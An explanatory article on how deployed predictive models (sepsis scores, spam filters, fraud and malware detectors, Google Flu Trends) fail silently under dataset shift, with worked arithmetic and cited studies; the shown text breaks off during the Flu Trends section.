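# Deployed predictive models that kept operating confidently after the world changed

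## What a predictive model does when the world it learned from changes

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that turns the facts of a new case into a score or forecast. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may be about to fall dangerously ill, banks to decide who gets a loan, and grocers to decide how much bread to order. The rule works only as long as new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. When they no longer do, the result is usually what engineers call a silent failure. The model keeps producing scores at the same rate and in the same format, with no error, alarm or shutdown to alert the people reading them that the scores are wrong.

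Documented cases range from spam filters in the early 2000s to models for hospitals, shops, power grids, credit and house prices in 2026. Some of these models became less accurate because the world changed, some never worked where they were installed, and for others nobody has shown that accuracy fell at all. Telling these cases apart takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### From past cases to a fixed rule

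A hypothetical hospital builds a deliberately crude model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by infection. It uses the records of 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 had sepsis and 900 did not. Fever appears in 80 of the records with sepsis and 90 of those without. So 170 patients had fever, and 80 of them had sepsis, a risk of 47%. Of the 830 patients without fever, 20 had sepsis, a risk of 2.4%. Training consists only of calculating these two risks, and the model is a table that lists them.

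Real models take in dozens or hundreds of inputs, and a training program puts a numerical weight on each one. The program adjusts the weights step by step until the scores fit the recorded outcomes about as closely as they can. Like the two-entry table, the finished model is a fixed rule. The developers stop the training, freeze the weights and install the model in the hospital's record system, where it computes a score for each new patient from that patient's inputs alone. Some organisations retrain their models on a schedule, but the rule doesn't change between retrainings.

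The hospital has to pick a threshold score for alerting a nurse, say 20%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that this choice sets how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. A threshold of 10% means that doctors will accept up to nine false alarms for each true one, and a threshold of 20% means up to four. The fever model produces 90 false alarms for 80 true ones, which is well within that limit.

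### What counts as a good model

There is no single number for accuracy, because a model can be good in one respect and bad in another.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The invented hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of those pairs, only the patient with sepsis has a fever, so the model ranks them correctly. Another 23,400 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700)/90,000 = 0.85.

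Calibration is agreement between stated and actual frequencies: of the cases scored 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the outcome. The fever model has perfect calibration on its own training records, by construction. Two further measures depend on the threshold. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really have the outcome, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the outcome that the model fails to flag, here 20 of 100. (Medical papers more often give the sensitivity, which is the other 80%.)

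A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers trained it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Testing a finished model on data from another place or period is called external validation, and it is the most important test for a model that people intend to use. ADNEX ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had a malignant tumour (a positive predictive value of 72%), and it missed 20 of the 434 malignant tumours (a false negative rate of 5%). But its risk estimates were too low overall, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than they implied.

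An AUROC cannot reveal that sort of calibration error. If every ADNEX score were divided by 100, an example Van Calster and colleagues suggest, the AUROC would stay the same, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

### Three changes and one unchanging score

Researchers describe changes in the world with a simple notation. X stands for the inputs (fever or no fever) and Y for the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis). P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y) is how common each outcome is. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome given the inputs, which the model is meant to estimate. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. It has three basic kinds, each of which could occur at the invented hospital.

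Suppose a virus gives a fever to 400 more patients who do not have sepsis. Now 570 patients have fever and, as before, 80 of them have sepsis, so the true risk with fever is 80/570, or 14%. The model still outputs 47%. This is called concept drift, because the probability of the outcome given the same input, P(Y|X), has changed. The nurses get 490 false alarms for 80 true ones, about six to one, when the most the hospital had decided to accept was four to one. A model with up-to-date numbers would send no alerts for fever. The risk for patients without fever has also risen, from 2.4% to 4.7%, because the virus moved 400 patients without sepsis out of that group. Adversarial drift is concept drift that people cause by changing their behaviour to get past the model.

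Suppose instead that there is no virus but sepsis halves, to 50 cases in 1,000 patients. Fever is as common as before in each group, affecting 80% of the 50 patients with sepsis and 10% of the other 950. That makes 40 true cases among 135 patients with fever, a risk of 30%, but the model still outputs 47%. This is label shift ("label" is the field's word for a recorded outcome). P(Y) has changed, while patients with a given outcome look the same as before.

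Label shift does not change how the model ranks patients. The AUROC is still 0.85 and the false negative rate is still 20%, because both depend only on what patients with and without sepsis look like, but the predicted percentages are now wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar case, a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury. Discrimination held steady while calibration decayed, partly because the injury's frequency had changed and partly because its relation to the inputs had. The harm depends on how people use the score. A true risk of 30% is still above the hospital's 20% threshold, so the nurses visit the same beds as they would with a corrected model. But a manager who adds up the scores to decide how many intensive-care beds to keep free would be badly misled.

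Label shift is also easy to correct. Anyone who knows the new base rate can adjust every score without retraining the model. Fever is eight times as common among patients with sepsis (80%) as among other patients (10%), so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, fever raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, which gives the same 47% as before. At a base rate of 5%, it raises them from 1:19 to 8:19, or 30%.

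For the last change, suppose the hospital begins to take in feverish patients from a neighbouring clinic. The number with fever doubles to 340 in every 1,000, but the risk for each of them stays the same, so 160 of them have sepsis. This is called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The model's output of 47% is still right. The nurses get twice as many alerts, but each flagged patient is as likely to have sepsis as before. The two-entry table does no worse here, though a more elaborate model might if the newly common patients were of a kind rare in its training records.

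| Among 1,000 patients | Alerts | Score for fever | True risk with fever | False negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 170 | 47% | 47% | 20% | 0.85 |
| Virus adds 400 fevers (concept drift) | 570 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Sepsis halves (label shift) | 135 | 47% | 30% | 20% | 0.85 |
| Fever doubles at the same risk (covariate shift) | 340 | 47% | 47% | 9% | 0.85 |

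### More alerts do not prove a model wrong

The alerts column is the only one the hospital can fill in on the day, but it is a poor guide to the others. Alerts double under covariate shift, when nothing is wrong, and fall when sepsis halves and the percentages become inaccurate. Two different situations can also produce the same count. If the virus had struck 170 patients instead of 400, the hospital would have seen 340 patients with fever, the same number as when the clinic sends its patients over. Temperatures alone could not distinguish the two cases, even though the true risk would be 24% with the virus and 47% with the clinic's patients.

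*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with a puzzle about a pneumonia model trained in August on chest X-rays. For months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, then in January it suddenly flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. Lipton and colleagues think a real surge in pneumonia is at least as plausible an explanation as a broken model. If pneumonia has surged, the model may be flagging too few people, because it was trained when the disease was rare.

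Under label shift, the share of patients the model flags can also be used to estimate the new sepsis rate. In the invented hospital, the model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, so if a share *s* of all patients has sepsis, it flags a share 0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). After sepsis halves, the model flags 13.5% of patients, and solving for *s* gives the correct rate of 5% without anyone having to diagnose a patient. During the virus, the model flags 57% of patients. The same equation then gives a sepsis rate of 67% when the real rate is 10%, with no sign that the label shift assumption has failed.

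The kind of shift matters a great deal, but researchers do not agree on what to call each kind. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues with making "dataset shift" the general term, and notes that researchers who work on continuous data streams commonly call every change concept drift. Covariate shift is often called "virtual concept drift", according to *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015). The kinds also overlap, because label shift changes P(Y|X) too, as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows and the fall from 47% to 30% illustrates. The sensible convention is to call a change label shift when the base rate alone accounts for it, and concept drift when it does not.

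Even the virus does not fit neatly under the strictest definitions, which reserve concept shift for cases where P(X) does not change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) has a fourth category for changes like the virus, in which the outcome is as common as before but appears differently in the inputs. According to the paper, shifts in healthcare usually combine several kinds.

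The data a medical model receives often changes because the hospital has started recording patients differently, even though the patients themselves are the same. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, collects examples from medical research. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its record software, because the new program stored identical measurements in a slightly different way. When the United States moved to a new edition of its diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories immediately became more or less common by over 20%. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight after new billing codes for sepsis took effect.

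### Why the scores keep coming

A frozen model applies the same calculation to every valid input and returns a score. A temperature of 39°C is valid whether a virus or a blood infection caused it. The hospital's software can reject malformed entries, such as a temperature of 390°C or a blank field, but drift produces well-formed data that passes these checks. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that a conventional program given the wrong type of input will often fail to compile or raise a warning when it runs, whereas machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently".

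Standard software monitoring does not help much either. Operations teams traditionally track whether a system is up, how fast it answers and how often it returns an error. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a system can pass all of those checks, returning technically valid responses, while its predictions get worse. The sepsis model would pass them throughout the virus. Its score would not become less confident either, because the 47% depends on the fever and the frozen table. More elaborate models also tend to stay confident on unfamiliar data, for reasons that researchers have studied since 2015. Doctors may therefore keep relying on an obsolete model without knowing it, as Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) warn in *dashi*, a paper on software for studying dataset shift.

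Comparing enough scores with what actually happened will reveal any performance drift, meaning a measured fall in a deployed model's accuracy over time from whatever cause. That comparison is held up by label delay, the time between a prediction and the moment its outcome becomes known. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical examples. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a reversed payment. A borrower defaults months after the lending decision. If the invented hospital reviews its charts for sepsis once a quarter, a virus that arrives in January and leaves in February will be gone before anyone can work out that the positive predictive value had dropped to 14%.

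Some outcomes are never observed. A bank that rejects an applicant does not find out whether that person would have repaid. A nurse who responds to an alert by giving antibiotics early may prevent the sepsis that the score predicted, and the alert will then look like a false alarm in the chart.

When outcomes aren't available, engineers monitor the inputs and use statistical alarms that go off when the inputs drift. Leest and colleagues report that these drift measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. Rabanser and colleagues write that data shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly, and that without outcomes, engineers can't compute the model's error directly to find out which shifts are harmful.

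An experiment by Leest and colleagues shows how badly an indirect estimate of a model's performance can fail. They took a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service, partly from how much each person listens, and simulated two ways for the recorded listening to fall. In one, the data contained more people who listened little. In the other, a database fault overwrote half of the activity records with zeros, although the subscribers' behaviour had not changed. A standard method estimates current performance by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not. Where listening had really declined, its estimate of the F1 score (a single figure that combines positive predictive value and sensitivity) was off by only 0.01 on average.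 Under the database fault it was off by 0.16, worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

### Automation that checks its own limits

An automated system can be designed to warn people when its inputs stop making sense. An airliner's autopilot, like a predictive model, turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule. On the Airbus A330, the flight computers also compare air data from three independent sources and discard a reading that strays too far from the other two, according to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air-accident investigators. If too few valid sources remain, the autopilot disconnects, with a red message and a distinctive "cavalry charge" sound. US regulations, in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, require a visual and an audible warning to each pilot when an autopilot disengages, distinct from every other warning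 in the cockpit. The sepsis model has no equivalent of the other two sensors. Nothing else in the hospital measures the risk of sepsis at that moment, so the model's estimate of 47% can't be checked against another measurement. Even a clear warning doesn't guarantee safety. The BEA was investigating Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and the aircraft stalled and hit the sea within five minutes.

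Engineered automation can also fail silently if its designers leave out checks on its inputs. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US transport-accident investigators to the autopilot's maker, describes a "silent" failure. NTSB investigators found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose 52 minutes after departure. The receiver had then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current, while the display on the bridge looked the same as before. A second, independent radio-navigation receiver was working on board, but the autopilot did not compare the two positions. The GPS receiver was also marking its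 data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

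## Spam filters and fraud detectors facing people who adapt, from the early 2000s

The people who built spam filters in the early 2000s knew that spammers would study the filters and change their messages to get through. These filters were among the first widely used predictive models whose builders expected the world to change. People who worked on detecting card fraud and malicious software came to expect the same.

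### How a word-based filter scores a message

*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) points out that a message is spam because somebody mails it blindly to masses of people, and that its text could in principle be about anything. In practice, spam had a distinctive vocabulary, which a program could learn by counting words.

The usual method was naive Bayes. The program counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Each word in a new message multiplies the odds of spam by the ratio of the two frequencies, just as fever multiplied the odds of sepsis by eight. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds start at 1:1, and a message contains three words that are 20, 10 and 8 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds rise to 1,600:1, a probability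 of 99.94%.

Designers set the threshold for blocking mail very high because users find a piece of spam mildly irritating but may give up on a filter that loses an important letter. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) mentions an early filter that blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being spam was above 99.9%. A message with estimated odds of 1,600:1 of being spam, or 99.94%, would just be blocked. If the sender adds one ordinary word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the odds fall to 160:1, or 99.4%, and the filter delivers the message with its advertisement unchanged.

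Fawcett, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, describes how spammers adapted to filters. Early spam had predictable subject lines, so mail programs soon began discarding it. When filters began to scan the message body too, senders broke up telltale words in ways that a person could still read, and padded the text with common English words. Some filters then removed the disguise and counted it as further evidence of spam. Changes like these, made to evade a filter, are called adversarial drift. Once spam also contains ordinary words, they no longer indicate legitimate mail, but a filter that is not updated still lowers the estimated odds of spam tenfold for each one.

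Spam also changed for reasons that had nothing to do with filters. In April 2003 a spam campaign for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes and soon faded, and most of the words peculiar to it then lost their predictive value. The proportion of spam varied too. Fawcett combined an archive of spam from 2002 with legitimate messages he had saved himself, and estimated that spam made up between 67% and 99% of the mail in a given week. In another person's mailbox it ranged from 32% to 90% from day to day. Because this label shift came on top of the drift, no fixed starting odds that a message is spam can be right for long.

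### A game with two players

Retraining on recent mail helps a filter keep up with short-lived trends in spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that it can't solve the problem of an opponent who adapts to the filter, because methods for handling concept drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier. They modelled the contest as a game. The classifier gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, with a far larger loss for blocking a legitimate message than for missing a spam. The adversary gains whenever a spam gets through and loses something with each change to a message, since a spam that has changed too much no longer sells anything.

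The classifier begins as ordinary naive Bayes. For each spam that the classifier would block, the adversary finds the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold. It makes those changes if the penalty is less than the value of delivery. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 units and each added word carried a penalty of one, so the adversary could add up to 20 words.

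In response, the classifier finds the original spams that the adversary would have turned into exactly the text of each incoming message, and adds up how common those originals were. If A(*x*) is what the adversary sends in place of *x*, the chance that a spammer sends *x′* is the sum of P(*x* | spam) over every *x* for which A(*x*) = *x′*. The filter can therefore block an innocent-looking message because it is the easiest disguise for a common kind of spam.

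Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters against an adversary that altered its messages to get past them. They used 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, and counted a blocked legitimate message as ten times as bad as a missed spam. On unaltered mail, naive Bayes missed 94 spams and blocked two legitimate messages. When the adversary could add words, it missed all 481, so a log of its decisions would have looked like a day with hardly any spam. The classifier that anticipated the adversary missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 spams and the classifier that anticipated the adversary missed 164.

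The recovery from 481 misses to 93 rests on five assumptions:

- Each player knows everything relevant about the other, including the filter's word counts and the adversary's costs.
- The adversary believes that it faces plain naive Bayes.
- The classifier believes that the adversary always makes its best move.
- Nobody has tampered with the training mail.
- Changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.

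Under these assumptions, the classifier knows the rule for disguising spam and can reverse it, so it does about as well as if there had been no disguise. It also avoids blocking legitimate mail, because the model assumes that spammers disguise every message they easily can. The filter therefore treats a message as legitimate if it looks like undisguised spam that would have been easy to disguise. This means it would also deliver ordinary spam from a sender who had not bothered to disguise it. Dalvi and colleagues left imperfect opponents and incomplete knowledge to future work, and they expected that people would always have to step in, because real adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

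They also ran the word-adding game for many rounds, and it never settled. The adversary added the most innocent-looking words, but after retraining those words no longer looked innocent because so much spam contained them. The adversary then switched to other words. After the next retraining, the abandoned words looked innocent again, so the adversary went back to them. The classifier's performance alternated between two values for as long as the game went on. Even in this simplified world, retraining had to be repeated and never solved the problem permanently.

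### Card fraud: late answers, and only for some cases

Email users see missed spam in their inbox the same day, but missed card fraud can take weeks to surface. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues worked with a payment company and described the detection process step by step in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017).

When somebody tries to pay, the terminal checks things like the PIN and the available balance, and hand-written rules block the most blatant frauds. Once a payment is authorised, a second set of hand-written rules and a trained model score its risk, and investigators telephone the holders of the riskiest cards. The larger of the paper's two datasets, which covers European online purchases from 2014 and 2015, had about 185,000 payments a day, of which 0.24% were fraudulent, and the investigators could check about 100 cards a day.

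The remaining payments are labeled later. Some cardholders find a charge they did not make and dispute it, which can take weeks. After a set period, such as a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine. If both the model and the cardholder miss a fraud, it enters the next training set labeled as genuine. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more for labels to arrive when they evaluate a fraud model.

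The investigators' verdicts are fresh, but they cover only the cards that the model ranked highest. If criminals invent a scheme that the model scores as low-risk, those frauds stay unlabelled until a victim complains. Checking a few payments at random would help, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say investigators would ignore such requests, because each one uses up a call that might have caught a likelier fraud. They also tried a standard statistical correction that gives less weight to the kinds of cases most likely to be selected. This made the results worse, because those cases are the likely frauds, which are the most useful examples for training the model.

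The paper simulates several ways of keeping the model current when the full set of labels arrives after a fixed delay of 15 days. The figures below are the average share of the 100 checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent.

| How the model learns | 2013 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, never updated | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Retrained daily on late labels | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Retrained daily on late labels and investigators' verdicts together | 0.25 | 0.25 |
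| Retrained daily with every label available at once (impossible in practice) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Retrained daily on investigators' verdicts alone | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Average of two models, one on verdicts and one on late labels | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In 2014–15, a model retrained daily on late labels found one more fraudulent card per 100 checks than a model left unchanged for months. The gain was small largely because the labels came late. An idealized model with instant labels, which are impossible in practice, learned from the same number of days of payments and found seven more. Pooling the investigators' verdicts with other labels also hurt, since models that treated the verdicts separately beat even the one with instant labels. Verdicts are few, so they have little influence when pooled with the far more numerous ordinary payments. They also concern the kind of suspicious payment that the model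 has to rank at the top of the list. The verdicts-only model ranked payments poorly overall, but that matters little to a team that can make 100 checks.

All of these numbers vary widely from day to day with the amount of fraud, and a real company's labels would arrive after different delays. Even so, a company that retrains its fraud model every night may not be keeping up with fraud.

### Malware detectors tested in time order

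In the 2010s, researchers reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for detectors of malicious Android apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this performance came from how researchers tested the detectors. They usually shuffled all the apps, trained on nine tenths of them and tested on the rest, so a detector could be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Because malware comes in families of closely related apps, the training set nearly always contained a relative of each malicious app in the test set. A deployed detector has no training examples from the families that appear the following year.

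Pendlebury and colleagues gathered 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and rebuilt two well-known malware detectors. The detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the data was shuffled, but only 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years.

The share of malware in the test data mattered as much as the order of the apps. The published score of 0.99 came from data in which 86% of the apps were malware, but among real Android apps the share is closer to 10%. One of the rebuilt detectors, trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. The test with 90% malware had few harmless apps, so the detector had little opportunity to raise false alarms.

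The study also measured how much labelling was needed to keep a detector up to date. Each month an expert labelled the apps the detector was least certain about, and the detector was retrained. Labelling 1% of the apps, or 709 over two years, raised the better detector's average score from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling 5% raised it to 0.78, and labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, 709 apps would take nine days and the full set would take 900, longer than the two-year test. Labelling a small number of well-chosen apps therefore gives most of the benefit, but the method can't find new malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

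Those results are old, but studies from 2026 find the same decay over longer periods. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, trained a range of detectors only on apps from 2013, and tested them on each later year. Detectors that examine an app's code and permissions scored about 0.9 on apps from 2014, about 0.4 on those from 2016 and 2017, and about 0.3 on average after that. Results varied widely between years and were not always worse in the later period.

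The detectors' ranking of apps held up much better than their F1 scores. For one typical detector, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.36, while AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. Part of the drop in F1 was therefore probably due to a threshold that no longer suited the scores. That would be easier to fix than the whole model, given enough recent labels to detect the problem. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps helped a lot but did not stop the decline. The best method that used it fell from 0.96 on apps from 2014 to 0.71 on those from 2018 and later.

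Two other papers from 2026 propose detectors that use language models to examine what an app does and reason about its purpose. *Moirae* reports accuracy between about 87% and 92% on apps from each year from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector trained on apps up to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. In *MARD*, the same older detector dropped to 71% by 2021 even with regular updates, while the new system stayed at about 93% in the most recent years. These differences are large, but the language models presumably learned from text written after 2021, some of which may describe the malware in the test. That would be the same fault that Pendlebury and colleagues found in the shuffled experiments, and only a test on apps newer than the language model could rule it out.

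### Spam and fraud written with language models

Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models wrote 51% of spam in April 2025 and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. According to Columbia Engineering, attackers mainly used the tools to remove typing and grammar mistakes, and their strategies stayed much the same. The study's lead author thinks this makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, because clumsy English is one of the clues a filter can use. But the study included only emails that Barracuda had already caught, so it could not measure whether more are getting through.

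The evidence about the effect on people is firmer. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* measured how 7,700 participants responded to test emails. Messages that a language model tailored to the recipient, using personal details from web searches, drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic messages did equally well whether a person or a language model wrote them, so the gain came from the tailoring. Tailored emails are also a problem for any filter that relies on many people receiving similar text, though the experiment tested readers, not filters. Neither study measured card fraud.

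### Does an expected opponent make people watch?

Spam filtering and fraud detection adopted constant updating early, probably because people in these fields expected opponents and watched for them. Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the only remedy then available was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly, and Fawcett was already advising a faster deployment cycle so that filters could keep pace with spammers. At the payment company, investigators wrote new rules as new schemes appeared.

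Researchers in these fields knew they faced opponents who adapt, but most were not among the first to test their models against the passage of time. Fawcett complained in 2003 that his colleagues treated spam as a fixed set of texts to sort. Fifteen years later, Pendlebury and colleagues found tests on shuffled data throughout research on Android malware, including their own earlier work. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues similarly complained that most papers on fraud assumed that labels arrive promptly. *ChequeMark* (2026), which proposes a detector for cheque fraud and tests it on synthetic data, still leaves a test in time order to future work.

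Attackers may not be the main source of change. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had drifted further than malware, especially in the structure of their code. Ordinary developers had adopted new tools and new versions of Android. A team that watched only for new attacks would have missed much of this drift. The finding does not prove that harmless apps caused most of the errors, and the two kinds of drift are hard to separate because malware adapts to resemble harmless apps, as *DRMD* (2025) notes.

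A better explanation is probably that the people who run spam filters and fraud detectors find out about their mistakes. A user who receives spam can complain within the hour, and someone has to pay for a disputed card charge. Researchers working with a fixed dataset get no such feedback, however much they know about criminals. This explanation fits the evidence above, although the published record covers researchers' habits far better than companies'. It also implies that even an alert company will miss frauds that no customer notices.

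Retraining a model every night gives opponents a new chance each day to tamper with its training data. Dalvi and colleagues had to assume that nobody had tampered with their training mail. Accidental corruption can do similar damage. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) warns that an alarm that tracks only the error rate can be set off by corrupted inputs, like the false zeros in the music-streaming data, as well as by real drift. Retraining on corrupted inputs fits the model to the errors, so the right response is to repair the fault and go back to the earlier model.

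## Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Unlike a spam filter, it had no opponents trying to get past it, and its engineers could check its estimates against figures that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published every week. Even so, Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013.

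### From 50 million searches to one percentage

Each week about 1,900 clinics and practices told the CDC what share of their visits were for flu-like illness, meaning a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat. The CDC published the national percentage on the Friday after the week ended, then revised it as late reports came in. Flu Trends estimated this percentage, rather than flu infections themselves, within about a day. Other illnesses cause the same symptoms, and flu-like illness does not necessarily track infection with the virus, as Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*.

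The engineers started with 50 million of the most common search queries in the United States and counted how often people typed each one every week from 2003. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that growth in Google's use would not be mistaken for an epidemic. Then they tested how well each query alone reproduced the CDC's percentages. They had 128 weeks of official figures for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points, and used 450 million small models to rank the queries.

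The Google Flu Trends team chose how many search queries to keep by adding them in order of rank and checking each larger set against official flu figures held back from fitting the model. The top 45 queries gave the best fit. "High school basketball" was in the top 100, because the basketball season coincides with flu season, but not in the top 45.

The final model had one input, *Q*, the share of searches that matched any of the 45 queries, and one output, *I*, the share of visits that were for flu-like illness. It related the two on a log-odds scale:

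ln(*I* / (1 − *I*)) = α · ln(*Q* / (1 − *Q*)) + error

If the odds that a search was about flu doubled, the model multiplied the estimated odds that a doctor's visit was for flu-like illness by 2^α, using the same α in every region and every week. It did not weight queries individually, so an unusual surge in even one could distort the estimate, as Copeland, Romano and colleagues explain in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account from 2013.

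When the engineers tested the model on 42 further weeks from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, where 1 is perfect. The test covered only one more ordinary winter after the four in the training data, so a query that people type in cold weather, whether or not anyone has flu, could also have done well.

### The pandemic that the first model missed

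A new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States in the spring of 2009 and kept spreading into the summer. The engineers had not fitted the model to any summer weeks, because the CDC had published no figures for them.

At the national peak that spring, 2.7% of visits were for flu-like illness, but Flu Trends estimated 1.5%. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found a far larger gap in New York City, where flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency visits in the worst week, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. From May to August, the national Flu Trends estimates stayed below the level expected when there is no epidemic.

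Google's own analysis, published two years later as *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), found that the correlation with official figures had dropped to 0.29 during the first wave. But Olson and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.91 for much the same months. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May because of the enormous media attention. Official figures jumped in the first of those weeks, so the omission may explain much of the difference.

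Neither the correlation nor the AUROC would have helped a health official much, because neither depends on the size of the estimates. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. In New York City the squared correlation was fairly high, at 0.78, but the estimate rose by only about 0.05 points for each extra percentage point of flu visits.

Cook and colleagues attributed the error largely to a change in what people searched for. Queries about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and "pnumonia" (a common misspelling), made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and during the pandemic people made them less often than expected from the number of doctor visits. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures closely. People with mild symptoms may also have gone to the doctor more readily in the first anxious weeks. Either way, this was concept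 drift, because a given share of flu searches now corresponded to more visits than before.

Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The new one used about 160 queries, and searches about symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, compared with 8% in the old one. Its estimates for the first wave had a 0.95 correlation with the official figures, but the engineers had trained it on data from those weeks. The autumn wave was a fairer test because the new model estimated it as it happened. It did well nationally, estimating a peak of 7.1% against an official 7.7%, but it placed the New York City outbreak three weeks too early.

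### Two years of overestimates

Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google would go on updating the model every year. In fact the next update came in August 2013. Copeland and colleagues say that the team evaluated the model after every flu season and left it alone because it was performing "quite well". (A Google engineer later wrote the opposite. The model "was retrained just once per year", according to Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. The list of revisions in Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, has none between 2009 and 2013.)

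The model looked accurate by Google's measure, the gap in percentage points between its estimates and the CDC's figures. Before the winter of 2012–13, its average error was 0.30 points. Its largest was 1.1 points, in the first week of January 2012, when Flu Trends estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) note in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that this estimate was nearly 65% too high. That winter's flu season was mild, so even a large relative error produced a small gap.

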